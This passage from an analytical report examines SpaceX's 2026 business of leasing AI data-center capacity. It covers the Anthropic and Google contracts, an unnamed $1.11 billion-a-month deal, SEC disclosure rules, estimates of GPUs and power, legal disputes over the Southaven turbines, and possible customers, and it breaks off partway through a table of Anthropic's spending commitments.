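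Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) argues that leasing computers has much better margins than selling AI directly. It also points to weak demand for Grok, which hardly registered in corporate technology budgets, while Claude was on track to bring in $40 billion of revenue, mostly from companies. A GPU earns more when leased to a customer short of capacity than when running a chatbot that few companies pay for. The column repeats the common misreading of the 11% utilization figure, but its point about demand does not depend on that figure.

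Some estimates of the profits were too optimistic. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the construction cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar concluded that Anthropic's fee would pay back SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. But the construction cost almost certainly leaves out the chips, the most expensive part. SpaceX's AI segment spent about $20 billion from the start of 2025 to March 2026, and had roughly one gigawatt at the end of that period. That is $20 million per megawatt, over seven times the figure in the draft, even without what xAI spent on Colossus 1 in 2024. At that cost, Anthropic's 590 megawatts would take nearly ten months of full fees to pay back, before electricity, staff and other running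 costs, which would still be very fast for a data center.

A return that fast could also help Grok. If SpaceX spends the rent on new machines, it will have less capacity now but more later. Before running costs, the three leases at their full rates would bring in about 90% of what SpaceX was spending on its AI segment in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $31 billion a year. Sean Cray, the Moody's analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI segment's revenue "doesn't strictly have to come from Grok".

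SpaceX's own prospectus contains the best argument against leasing. In it, SpaceX told investors that leadership in AI would go to companies that could expand their computing capacity quickly, because cheap and plentiful computation leads to better models, which attract more users. By that reasoning, leasing gave Anthropic and Google this advantage, and the rent compensated SpaceX for falling behind. SpaceX also wrote that control of the "physical stack" of chips, data centers and power would decide the future of AI, which favors SpaceX as the owner. But its customers can leave at short notice, so it has less control than the phrase suggests.

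Curry raised a problem for investors who had bought the shares because of Grok. Before the listing, Goldman Sachs had forecast that SpaceX's AI revenue would reach $322 billion by the end of the decade, and the three leases come to less than 9% of that. Curry argued that without a leading model, SpaceX would have to expand its data centers enormously to reach the forecast, becoming in effect the largest neocloud in the world. By June, all of xAI's founders except Musk had left, which weakened the case for Grok.

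In the Puck article, a commentator named Dessai took the opposite view, that the race to develop models "might already be over" and infrastructure was now the better opportunity. This is too strong, since Anthropic and Google would not have agreed to such rents unless they still expected to gain a lot from their models. Counterpoint Research said both companies were paying a possible competitor because nobody else could offer capacity on this scale at the time.

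That advantage could fade. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers might leave once they found cheaper capacity, and asked whether leasing was a one-off or a permanent part of SpaceX's business. By July, Meta had emerged as another possible supplier. Reuters reported that it was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years.

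In the summer of 2026, the case for leasing was stronger than the case against it. xAI had been using its GPUs poorly, Grok still had more capacity than the year before, and the tenants were paying prices that might not last. The case against leasing grows with time, because each year that rival models improve faster than Grok makes the reclaimed GPUs less useful to it.

### The Pentagon talks and the August results

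On 17 July the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was in talks to provide the Pentagon with data center capacity for running AI models, in a deal that could be worth billions of dollars. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who described the report two days later, stressed that the deal was not final. The potential deal is therefore not included in the $27.8 billion. It is also separate from the two Space Force awards for communications and sensing satellites that SpaceX discussed in its August results.

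SpaceX published those results, its first as a listed company, on 4 August. The $1.6 billion from the new cloud agreements made up about nine tenths of the AI segment's revenue growth since the first quarter, before Google or Reflection had paid a full fee. The segment's operating loss fell by about half, to $1.26 billion.

On the call with investors, Musk said that SpaceX now expected to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in 2030 instead of 2031, Fortune (2026) reported. Johnsen's target was $100 billion in annualized revenue by December. He said that the cloud contracts and the purchase of Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to but not yet completed, had made that achievable.

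The three leases alone would not bring SpaceX's revenue to $100 billion a year. Its second-quarter revenue of $7.8 billion equals about $31 billion a year. Replacing the quarter's lease income with the full fees of all three customers would raise this to roughly $53 billion. The other $47 billion would have to come from Cursor, growth at Starlink and SpaceX's other businesses, and new computing contracts.

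## September 2026: what SpaceX said about the new contract

On 10 September, Johnsen told the Goldman Sachs Communacopia and Technology Conference that SpaceX had closed another hosting deal earlier that month, for $1.11 billion a month starting 1 December. Press accounts give few other details about the deal, and some go beyond his reported words.

### A new deal, but perhaps not a new customer

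The News International's headline referred to a "fourth billion-dollar AI customer" for SpaceX, and Insider Monkey's *SpaceX Says a Mystery AI Customer Adds $1.11 Billion a Month* described a "new, unnamed hosting customer". Reporters attribute narrower wording to Johnsen himself. The body of The News International's article reports that he announced "another hosting deal". Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, also put "hosting deal" in quotation marks in a post on its news page, *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026* (2026). Neither article quotes him as saying that the customer was new.

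The difference matters because an existing customer that rents a second block of machines also signs another hosting deal. Anthropic did much the same in May, when it added part of Colossus 2 to Colossus 1. The press reports establish only that there was a new deal. The recording of the talk should show what Johnsen said, since SpaceX (2026) had promised a public audio webcast and a replay.

The count of four is doubtful too. On the August results call, Johnsen said the company had contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud services revenue in the first weeks of the third quarter (transcript, SpaceX 2026). The revenue would come in over six months, with capacity ramping up from October. He did not name a customer. This can't be the Google or Reflection contract, because both became public in June, before the quarter began. The September contract was therefore at least the fifth large deal of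 the year, unless the $6.7 billion came from extending an older contract.

Spread evenly over six months, $6.7 billion is $1.12 billion a month, almost exactly the September fee. The dates suggest that Johnsen announced two different deals, since he said one was signed in July and the other in September, and the first was to start in October and the second in December. SpaceX may have sold two blocks of similar size at a similar price. The September deal could also have replaced or extended the July one, in which case adding them together would count some of the money twice.

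### What SpaceX left out

SpaceX had disclosed much more about Google's contract in June, including the number of GPUs, the end date and the delivery deadline. Outsiders have to guess most of these terms for the September contract from what the company has said about its leases in general.

| Term | September contract | What SpaceX's other statements suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Not named | An AI company, according to ServerNews |
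| Site | Not disclosed | Probably Colossus 2 or a newer site, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 |
| Chips | Not disclosed | Nvidia chips, of unknown model and number |
| Power | Not disclosed | Part of the more than 2 gigawatts planned for the end of 2026 |
| Length | Not disclosed | Typically three years |
| Exit terms | Not disclosed | Generally 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Ramp | Not disclosed | Earlier contracts had one, at a reduced fee |

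The computing could come from Colossus 2 or from another site. ServerNews reported in September that SpaceX was working on a third data center in Southaven and a fourth near Memphis. The chips are probably Nvidia's, because Musk said in August that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia hardware.

The entries for length and exit terms come from SpaceX's quarterly reports, which Cape Fear Advisors compared. In August, SpaceX wrote that customers generally pay monthly fees and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". In October, it wrote that its cloud contracts typically last three years, with the same notice period. Both statements describe contracts as a group, and the one signed in September could differ. The News International reported that SpaceX's contracts run for about six months, which is probably a loose description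 of the time before a customer can leave. If the September contract has an initial period of three months followed by 90 days' notice, as Anthropic's did in June, SpaceX can count on about $6.7 billion from it, half the annualized value in the headlines.

Without the number of chips, investors also cannot check Johnsen's August claim that the economics were becoming more favorable with each agreement. The higher price per GPU in Google's contract fits the claim, but the price per GPU in the September contract is unknown.

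It is also unclear whether the customer owes the whole $1.11 billion for December. Johnsen reportedly said the deal takes effect on 1 December. Unless SpaceX delivers all the machines by then, the first payments could be smaller.

### Whether SpaceX had to file the contract

US rules don't require a listed company to publish every large contract. Under Item 1.01 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between quarterly reports, a company has four business days to disclose a "material definitive agreement", which, with a few exceptions, means one outside the ordinary course of business. For a contract signed between 1 and 10 September, the deadline would have fallen between 8 and 16 September.

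SpaceX did not report the contract under Item 1.01 of Form 8-K, which covers material agreements made outside the ordinary course of business. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten 8-Ks from SpaceX between the June prospectus and the end of October, and only one contained an Item 1.01 disclosure, for the merger with Cursor. SpaceX evidently treats its computing leases as ordinary business.

Similar rules determine whether a company must publicly file the text of a contract. Item 601 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for company disclosures, exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, with four exceptions. The most relevant exception is for a contract on which the company's business is "substantially dependent". In June, when the SEC's staff asked about the Anthropic contract, SpaceX argued that this exception did not apply.

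The argument is easier to make for the September contract. Its monthly fee is about 13% of the $8.3 billion that SpaceX needs in December to meet its revenue goal, so losing the customer would hurt but leave most of the business intact. By September, SpaceX had also signed several of these contracts and was telling investors that they were the largest source of its expected growth. That supports treating them as ordinary business, although one can question whether renting out data centers is ordinary for a rocket company.

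Announcing the deal at a conference was also allowed. The SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") prohibits companies from giving important news to selected investors before everyone else, and a public webcast with advance notice normally satisfies it. SpaceX had published the date and time of the talk two weeks earlier, on 27 August. Nasdaq, where SpaceX's shares trade, requires prompt disclosure of news likely to affect a company's share price, but it accepts any method that complies with Regulation FD.

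SpaceX faced more pressure to disclose its contracts before the June share sale than after it. Once listed, it could describe new leases in general terms without naming the customers.

Accounting rules are unlikely to reveal the customer soon. A company has to report when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but it may identify the customer by a letter. SpaceX has reported a "Customer B", which Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, identified as Anthropic in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. SpaceX would not have to report a new customer that started paying on 1 December in its 2026 annual report, because one month's fee of $1.11 billion is less than 10% of the $12.5 billion in revenue it earned in the first half of the year alone. A new customer is more likely to appear in the report for the first quarter of 2027, when three months of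 fees would come to $3.3 billion, or 13% of revenue if SpaceX were then earning $25 billion a quarter.

### Where the $41.1 billion comes from

The total adds the new contract's $13.32 billion to the $27.84 billion from Anthropic, Google and Reflection. The exact sum is $41.16 billion, which rounds to $41.2 billion. The published figure of $41.1 billion is the sum of the rounded amounts, $27.8 billion and $13.3 billion. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that somebody added up numbers from earlier news reports.

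Reports disagree on the source of the total. Basenor links it to Sawyer Merritt, a commentator on X, and lists only one source, a post Merritt made 77 minutes after Johnsen's talk was scheduled to start. ServerNews, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, attributes the total to Johnsen.

The total more likely came from Merritt or another outsider. It includes only contracts whose monthly fees were already public, and it omits the $6.7 billion of July business that Johnsen had announced himself. As chief financial officer, he would have had little reason to leave that out. If the July and September deals are separate, adding July's at its average monthly rate raises the total to about $54.6 billion a year.

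*SpaceX добавила себе ещё $13,3 млрд в год на дата-центрах* (Darth Sahara, 2026) treated the total as current income, as ServerNews did. Later in the same article, Basenor gives just over $28 billion for all four contracts, but that is roughly the total for the three older ones.

The $41.1 billion figure was soon out of date, because it was based on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay in the spring. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic said in a registration statement of 26 October that it would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December. At that rate, Anthropic, Google and Reflection alone would pay about $50 billion a year. The September contract adds to this total only if its customer is not Anthropic.

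### The $100 billion goal

The new deal made Johnsen more confident that SpaceX would reach its $100 billion revenue goal by the end of the year, The News International reported. The goal is SpaceX's expected December revenue, including Cursor's, multiplied by 12, so the company needs $8.33 billion that month.

Because the contract starts on 1 December, it adds $13.3 billion to the annualized figure, whereas a 1 January start would have added nothing to the goal. The July business also looks larger on this measure. SpaceX described it as $6.7 billion over six months, but annualizing its average monthly revenue gives $13.4 billion.

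The Information objected in August that annualized revenue is "not a real metric". The calculation is legitimate for a business with steady subscriptions, such as Starlink, but less so for rocket launches, whose revenue varies with the schedule. An extra $100 million of launch revenue in December would add $1.2 billion to the annualized figure. The goal will also be hard for investors to verify unless SpaceX publishes the December figure separately, because quarterly accounts combine October, November and December.

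The four contracts in the $41.1 billion total would supply 41% of the goal if every customer paid the full fee in December. Adding the July business and the rest of the company at its second-quarter level gives a rough estimate of how much was still missing in September:

| Source of revenue | Annualized |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (spring terms), Google and Reflection | $27.8 billion |
| September contract | $13.3 billion |
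| July business, at its average monthly rate | $13.4 billion |
| Everything else, at the second-quarter rate | $24.8 billion |
| Total | $79.3 billion |
| Still needed to reach $100 billion | $20.7 billion |

Cursor and growth at Starlink could fill some of the gap. Starlink's segment grew 32% from the first quarter to the second, and Johnsen said he expected all three parts of the company to grow, with cloud services contributing the most.

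Anthropic's larger fee could make up the rest, but it is unclear how much of that fee the table already includes. If the July and September deals are both part of Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month, the total falls to about $75 billion. If both are with other customers, it rises to about $102 billion, and SpaceX would reach the goal without growth elsewhere. But the higher estimate assumes full fees in December, the month Anthropic expected to receive the last of its capacity.

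On the August call, Musk said that the $100 billion goal was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would get there "if we basically did nothing". Taken literally, his remarks imply that the September contract would come on top of the $100 billion, bringing the annualized figure to about $113 billion. But Johnsen reportedly said only that the contract strengthened his confidence in the existing goal. The August forecast may already have included contracts that SpaceX was still negotiating, or Johnsen may have preferred a target the company could beat.

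### How investors and analysts responded

SpaceX had first presented the goal with its August results. Its shares then fell by as much as 11%, to below the offer price of $135 and close to half their June peak, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Investors were selling shares in companies that spent heavily on AI, and SpaceX had just reported $18.4 billion of capital spending in one quarter. Many also expected more shares to come onto the market, because insiders holding about $101 billion of stock would soon be free to sell.

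ServerNews put SpaceX's market value at around $2 trillion by 14 September. This was below its peak of about $3 trillion but about 12% above its valuation at the listing, so the shares had recovered since early August. The new contract may have helped, but the recovery took more than a month and can't be credited to one announcement.

Analysts on the August call had already asked about the main uncertainties that the September deal would raise. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices. Musk answered that production of memory chips was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more, so prices should rise. A shortage supports rents for machines that SpaceX already owns, but it also raises the price of the many new machines SpaceX has to buy to keep adding customers.

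John Hodulik of UBS asked how much of its capacity SpaceX would have to keep for training Grok. Musk guessed about 10%, with the rest going to inference or outside customers. That would leave room for many more leases, which Merritt expected after the September announcement, though he said SpaceX might decide to use the new capacity itself.

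## How much computing capacity $1.11 billion a month buys

No public source gives the capacity behind the September contract. The best basis for an estimate is what SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google, the two customers for which it disclosed both a fee and a number of chips. By this estimate, the contract covers roughly 130,000 to 160,000 new GPUs, which would draw about 300 megawatts.

### From dollars to GPUs

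Under the June terms, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or $3,850 per GPU per month ($5.27 an hour). Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $8,360 per GPU per month ($11.46 an hour). $1.11 billion a month would rent about 289,000 GPUs at Anthropic's rate but only about 133,000 at Google's.

Much of the difference comes from the age of the chips. About 190,000 of Anthropic's are older H100s and H200s at Colossus 1, based on figures in Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, counts 110,000 GB200s as equal to 278,000 H100s in its site profile *Colossus 2* (2026), so one GB200 has about the computing power of two and a half H100s.

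By this ratio, Anthropic's GPUs are equivalent to about 531,000 H100s, at $3.22 an hour each, and Google's to 278,000, at $4.53. Google therefore pays about 40% more for the same computation, instead of more than twice as much. The comparison assumes that Google received chips of the GB200's generation or similar, which SpaceX has not confirmed.

Urgency probably explains most of the remaining 40%. Most of Anthropic's machines were already running, while SpaceX had less than four months to get Google's online. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), argues that SpaceX prices capacity by its value to the customer, while most providers add a margin to their costs. SpaceX can do this because it delivers large clusters within three to five months.

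Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by running its models on a gigawatt of GB300s. Google's rent is about $50 billion a year per gigawatt. The estimate comes from a simulation and excludes the cost of developing the models, but even half that amount would cover the rent.

The exit terms explain little of the gap, because both contracts have the same 90-day exit. In June, SpaceX could count on Anthropic as a customer until about early November, six months after the contract began. It could count on Google until the end of March 2027, six months after the full fee began.

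### Which price fits a December start

Google's price is a better guide to the September contract than Anthropic's June price. Because Colossus 1 is taken, a customer starting in December would almost certainly get newer chips. On its October results call, SpaceX spoke of bringing roughly 200,000 GB300s online per month, according to transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors compared. Johnsen also claimed in August that the economics were improving with each agreement, which makes a return to Anthropic's June price unlikely.

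Market prices in late November were close to what Google pays. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rent of a B300, the GPU inside a GB300 system, at $10.85 an hour and the slightly older B200 at $9.52. At those prices, $1.11 billion a month would rent about 140,000 B300s or 160,000 B200s. The older H100 rented for much less in mid-October, at $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

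In August, Ontiveros and colleagues assumed that a GB300 rents for only $3 an hour, far below these prices. They called this a neocloud price and considered it conservative. The $3 and the prices above can hardly be for the same kind of rental. The $3 may be for long contracts that the customer cannot leave, while the November prices may be for short rentals during a shortage. At $3 an hour, the September customer would get over 500,000 GPUs, which would need about a gigawatt of power. But SpaceX had charged Google nearly four times as much in June and had no obvious reason to give the next customer such a discount.

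### From GPUs to megawatts

Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of power for its 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. Newer chips need more. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Epoch AI, lists 210 megawatts for a cluster of 110,000 GB200s and 220 megawatts for the same number of GB300s, or about 2 kilowatts per GB300. These figures cover the whole server around each GPU. Anthropic's mix of old and new chips averages about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU.

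The table applies 1.5 kilowatts to the first row and 2 kilowatts to the others. All the GPU and power figures are estimates.

| Price assumed | Per GPU-hour | GPUs for $1.11 billion a month | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms, old and new chips | $5.27 | 289,000 | 440 MW |
| Anthropic, adjusted to new chips only | $8.14 | 187,000 | 370 MW |
| B200, November market | $9.52 | 160,000 | 320 MW |
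| B300, November market | $10.85 | 140,000 | 280 MW |
| Google, June terms | $11.46 | 133,000 | 265 MW |

The power estimates vary less than the GPU counts because the cheaper chips also use less electricity. The first row is the least likely, since it would require a large supply of H100s and H200s, which SpaceX no longer had available to rent out. The second is possible if the customer negotiated as good a deal as Anthropic's. The last three rows give the most likely range, 265 to 320 megawatts, which is about the size of Colossus 1.

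Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, which would put the September contract at about 270 to 440 megawatts. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because their price range may come from the same two deals. Anthropic's June contract works out at about $30 million per megawatt and Google's at about $50 million.

The data center would need more electricity than the table shows. Epoch AI's estimates for all the computing equipment at Colossus 2 are about 14% higher than SpaceX's figures for the GPU servers, and cooling needs additional electricity.

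### Whether SpaceX can deliver it

Colossus 2 has grown fast enough to make delivery plausible. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power by counting the cooling equipment in satellite images. It estimates that SpaceX had 110,000 GPUs there by October 2025, 220,000 by April 2026 and at least 440,000 by mid-June, when the computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts.

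Epoch AI's general list of data centers, which appears to be more recent, puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. That makes it the largest known AI data center, ahead of the 1,037-megawatt one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 has grown by 300 megawatts since June, about as much as the September contract requires.

SpaceX's own measure, "nameplate compute", has grown similarly. It is the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their power draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. It rose from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June to 1.7 at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). In October, Musk predicted 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year.

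That would require SpaceX to speed up considerably. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the third quarter's increase equals about 150,000 GPUs, or 50,000 a month. On the October call, SpaceX mentioned 200,000 a month, four times that rate. The September contract would take less than a month's supply at the higher rate, compared with nearly three months' supply at the third-quarter rate.

The company was clearly in a hurry. In early October it offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to an internal email that Business Insider saw and EconoTimes described.

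SpaceX's plans for the end of 2026 go well beyond this contract. Musk was aiming for more than a million GPUs by then, mainly at Colossus 2, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report. Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026) gives a total of nearly 1.44 million across all sites after the 660,000 are added, which implies a starting point of about 780,000. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the earlier total at 770,000. The plan fits Musk's power target, since 660,000 GB300s would add about 1.3 gigawatts, bringing SpaceX's total from 1.4 gigawatts in June to 2.7.

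Several new buildings could house the machines. Ontiveros and colleagues expected one in Memphis, nicknamed MiniHard, to reach 450 to 500 megawatts only about five months after its walls started going up in March. That would be more than enough for the September contract. In August, Epoch AI expected the third building at Colossus 2, probably the same one, not to be complete until February 2027. But Epoch's later figure was higher, which suggests that SpaceX was already using part of the building or had found room elsewhere.

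Musk has since announced two more sites in Southaven, called Gun Range and Spam, both due by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). In *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026), Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel expect Gun Range to take about four months to build.

### How much SpaceX has already promised

SpaceX has to supply its other customers at the same time. The next table combines the GPU numbers SpaceX has disclosed with estimates for the rest. The estimates in the last three rows assume a price per GPU between the November market price of a B200 and the price Google pays.

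| Commitment | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | 325,000 | 500 MW |
| Google | 110,000 | 220 MW |
| Reflection AI | 18,000 (estimate) | 35 MW |
| September contract | 133,000–160,000 (estimate) | 265–320 MW |
| July business | 133,000–160,000 (estimate) | 265–320 MW |
| Anthropic's increase to $3.1 billion a month | 221,000–266,000 (estimate) | 440–530 MW |
| Total, if all are separate | 940,000–1,040,000 | 1.7–1.9 GW |

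If all six commitments are separate, they would need at least all the capacity SpaceX had at the end of September, leaving none for Grok. SpaceX would then need its planned year-end expansion to 1.44 million GPUs, which would leave at least 400,000 for its own models. That is well above the tenth of capacity that Musk guessed Grok's training would need.

The table may count some machines twice, because the July and September deals could both be part of Anthropic's increase. If so, the total falls to about 700,000 GPUs and 1.2 to 1.3 gigawatts. SpaceX could have supplied that from the capacity it had in September, but the remaining 400 megawatts or so would have been barely enough for Grok and everything else.

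SpaceX could probably deliver most of the capacity in the September contract close to 1 December. Delivery in stages over several weeks is more likely than a complete cluster on the first day, because SpaceX was still adding machines for other customers throughout the autumn.

### The 10-gigawatt ambition

SpaceX's goals for 2027 are far larger. In August, Musk said capacity would be closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of that year. That could take more than two million of Nvidia's next-generation chips, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. On the October call he raised the figure again, saying he would be surprised by less than 13 gigawatts and that there was a small chance of more than 20.

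Knuhtsen and colleagues think 13 gigawatts is possible. They counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at the start of November and say they have identified sites for more than nine gigawatts. They estimate that 13 gigawatts is roughly all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999. Their evidence for the current construction is good because it includes satellite images. The rest of the forecast requires SpaceX to build several times faster than it ever has, and many of the sites still need electricity.

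The September contract does not depend on these goals, but they matter for its price. Another 10 gigawatts or more would ease the shortage that lets SpaceX charge so much, and a customer with a 90-day exit clause could then ask for a lower fee or leave.

### Gas turbines and permits

Electricity may limit SpaceX more than chips do. The company powers Colossus 2 mainly with gas turbines at a plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a kilometer across the state line from Memphis. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines there in February 2026, with a capacity of about 495 megawatts, and 69 in July, with over 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi to get faster approval, while SemiAnalysis says it did so to avoid permitting.

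Even 1.2 gigawatts is slightly less than the 1.246 gigawatts that Epoch AI now gives for the computing equipment at Colossus 2, not counting cooling. Knuhtsen and colleagues found a similar shortfall in Musk's wider plans, which have just over eight gigawatts of power supply for more than nine gigawatts of data centers. They write that SpaceX builds so quickly that it often finds the power after construction has started.

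Part of the solution is to buy mobile gas and diesel generators. ServerNews reported that Musk had paid $1 billion for APR Energy, which has a fleet of them. SpaceX is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, possibly the largest battery installation in the world. Batteries can smooth out sudden changes in demand, but they don't generate power. If the site draws 1.2 gigawatts, these would run it for about five hours.

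SpaceX faces lawsuits over the turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act, accusing the company of running the Southaven turbines without the required permits. Residents have also complained about noise. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle those complaints and partly to house construction workers.

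SpaceX responded to the permit claim mainly by arguing that its turbines were "mobile sources". A power plant normally needs an air permit before construction, while vehicles and other mobile machines follow different rules. Many of the turbines arrived on trucks, which gave the company a basis for the argument. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that letting private groups enforce the law was unconstitutional.

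Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, and Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, also covered the ruling. The case can now continue, but the judge did not decide whether SpaceX broke the law. Still, the ruling removes the company's simplest defense, because a turbine that isn't a mobile source falls under the rules for power plants.

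The federal government has sided with SpaceX. It asked the judge to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, but the judge refused (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

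SpaceX also cited national security when it asked an appeals court to pause the suit, saying that the military relies on Grok for targeting, Bot Mutiny reported. The leasing business weakens this argument, because much of the electricity from Southaven runs machines that SpaceX rents to other companies, and the military's use of Grok does not depend on those machines.

State regulators have been more helpful to the company. Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the plant after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The ruling gives SpaceX a legal basis for much of its future power supply but does not settle whether the company needed permits for the turbines it was already running.

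The permit may not cover all the power SpaceX needs, either. If the permanent turbines have the same average output as the 69 on site in July, 41 of them would supply about 710 megawatts, some 500 less than the whole plant. Larger permanent turbines, which are possible, would narrow the gap. Otherwise, if a court stopped SpaceX from running the other turbines, the company would lose more power than the entire September contract probably requires. The case had only just survived the motion to dismiss, so a final judgment before December was very unlikely, and the lawsuit is a greater risk to later months of the contract than to its start.

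## September and October 2026: who the customer may be

SpaceX has not named the customer. The News International and ServerNews did not name it in their September reports on Johnsen's talk, nor did the Chinese financial news report *SpaceX再签AI算力大单* (李, 2026). Anthropic is the most likely customer, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's filings show that it greatly enlarged its contracts with SpaceX between June and October 2026, by amounts that would fit the September contract. Neither company has confirmed the link. Bloomberg's report that Anthropic is Customer B does not establish who signed the September contract, because it concerns third-quarter revenue, earned before that contract began.

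### The other candidates

The evidence of talks with Microsoft is stronger than for most other candidates. SpaceX's AI unit discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft over the summer, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, from The Information. Microsoft also had a use for the machines, because Anthropic had committed to buying $31.4 billion of computing from it between November 2026 and May 2033, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

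The talks do not seem to have led to a contract by the autumn. On 18 November, less than two weeks before the September contract was due to start, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would lease computing from SpaceX if capacity were available. He gave no price or start date and did not confirm any agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026). Nadella could have been talking about a second lease, but it would have been odd for him to describe leasing as only a possibility if Microsoft had been about to start paying SpaceX $1.11 billion a month.

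Google is harder to rule out. On 28 November, Musk wrote on X that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us" (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). He gave no terms, and Google did not respond to a request for comment that Bloomberg sent outside business hours. If Google were the September customer, it would already have agreed to more than double its monthly payments, from $920 million to $2.03 billion. Musk's wording suggests an earlier stage than a signed agreement, although Google could have signed in September and wanted still more by November.

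When a user compared Google and Anthropic as customers, Musk replied that he was not sure which would buy more. He did not mention a third company, though one paying $1.11 billion a month would be a bigger customer than Google under its June contract. His omission is only weak evidence against a third company, since SpaceX was keeping the customer's name private.

OpenAI seems unlikely to be the customer. EconoTimes also reported in November that, according to Musk, SpaceX's outlook assumed no future sales of computing to OpenAI. Musk might not count a contract already signed as a future sale, but $13.3 billion a year would be a lot to leave out of an outlook. His hostility toward OpenAI, which he co-founded and later sued, is weaker evidence, because he called Anthropic evil three months before leasing it a data center.

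Meta could afford such a contract and trains large models of its own. But Reuters reported in July that Meta was negotiating to lease computing capacity to Anthropic, which would make it SpaceX's competitor. Meta could still be the customer, because a large company can be short of one kind of chip while it has others to spare.

The Pentagon is another candidate because of its July talks with SpaceX, which *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal* (Chen, 2026) also reported. 李 writes that some analysts suspected the Pentagon was behind the $6.7 billion of business that SpaceX signed in July, but does not name them or give their reasons. The case is even weaker for the September contract, because the Pentagon normally announces large contracts unless they are classified, and ServerNews described the September customer as an AI company.

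Reflection AI is almost certainly not the customer. It depends on investors for funding, and the September contract costs more than seven times the $150 million a month that Reflection already pays SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

### The $84.5 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus

Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. On 29 September, Reuters reported on a draft prospectus in which Anthropic put its agreements with Musk's AI company at up to $84.5 billion through 2029. The money would pay for Nvidia-based computing capacity, most of which Anthropic could cancel on 90 days' notice. 龙 notes in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* that the total was almost twice the roughly $45 billion SpaceX had disclosed in May.

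The $84.5 billion is a maximum, and the rest of the draft makes this clear. Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners and said that about 80% of it was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. KSL lists the amounts:

| Partner | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion |
| Google | $111.1 billion |
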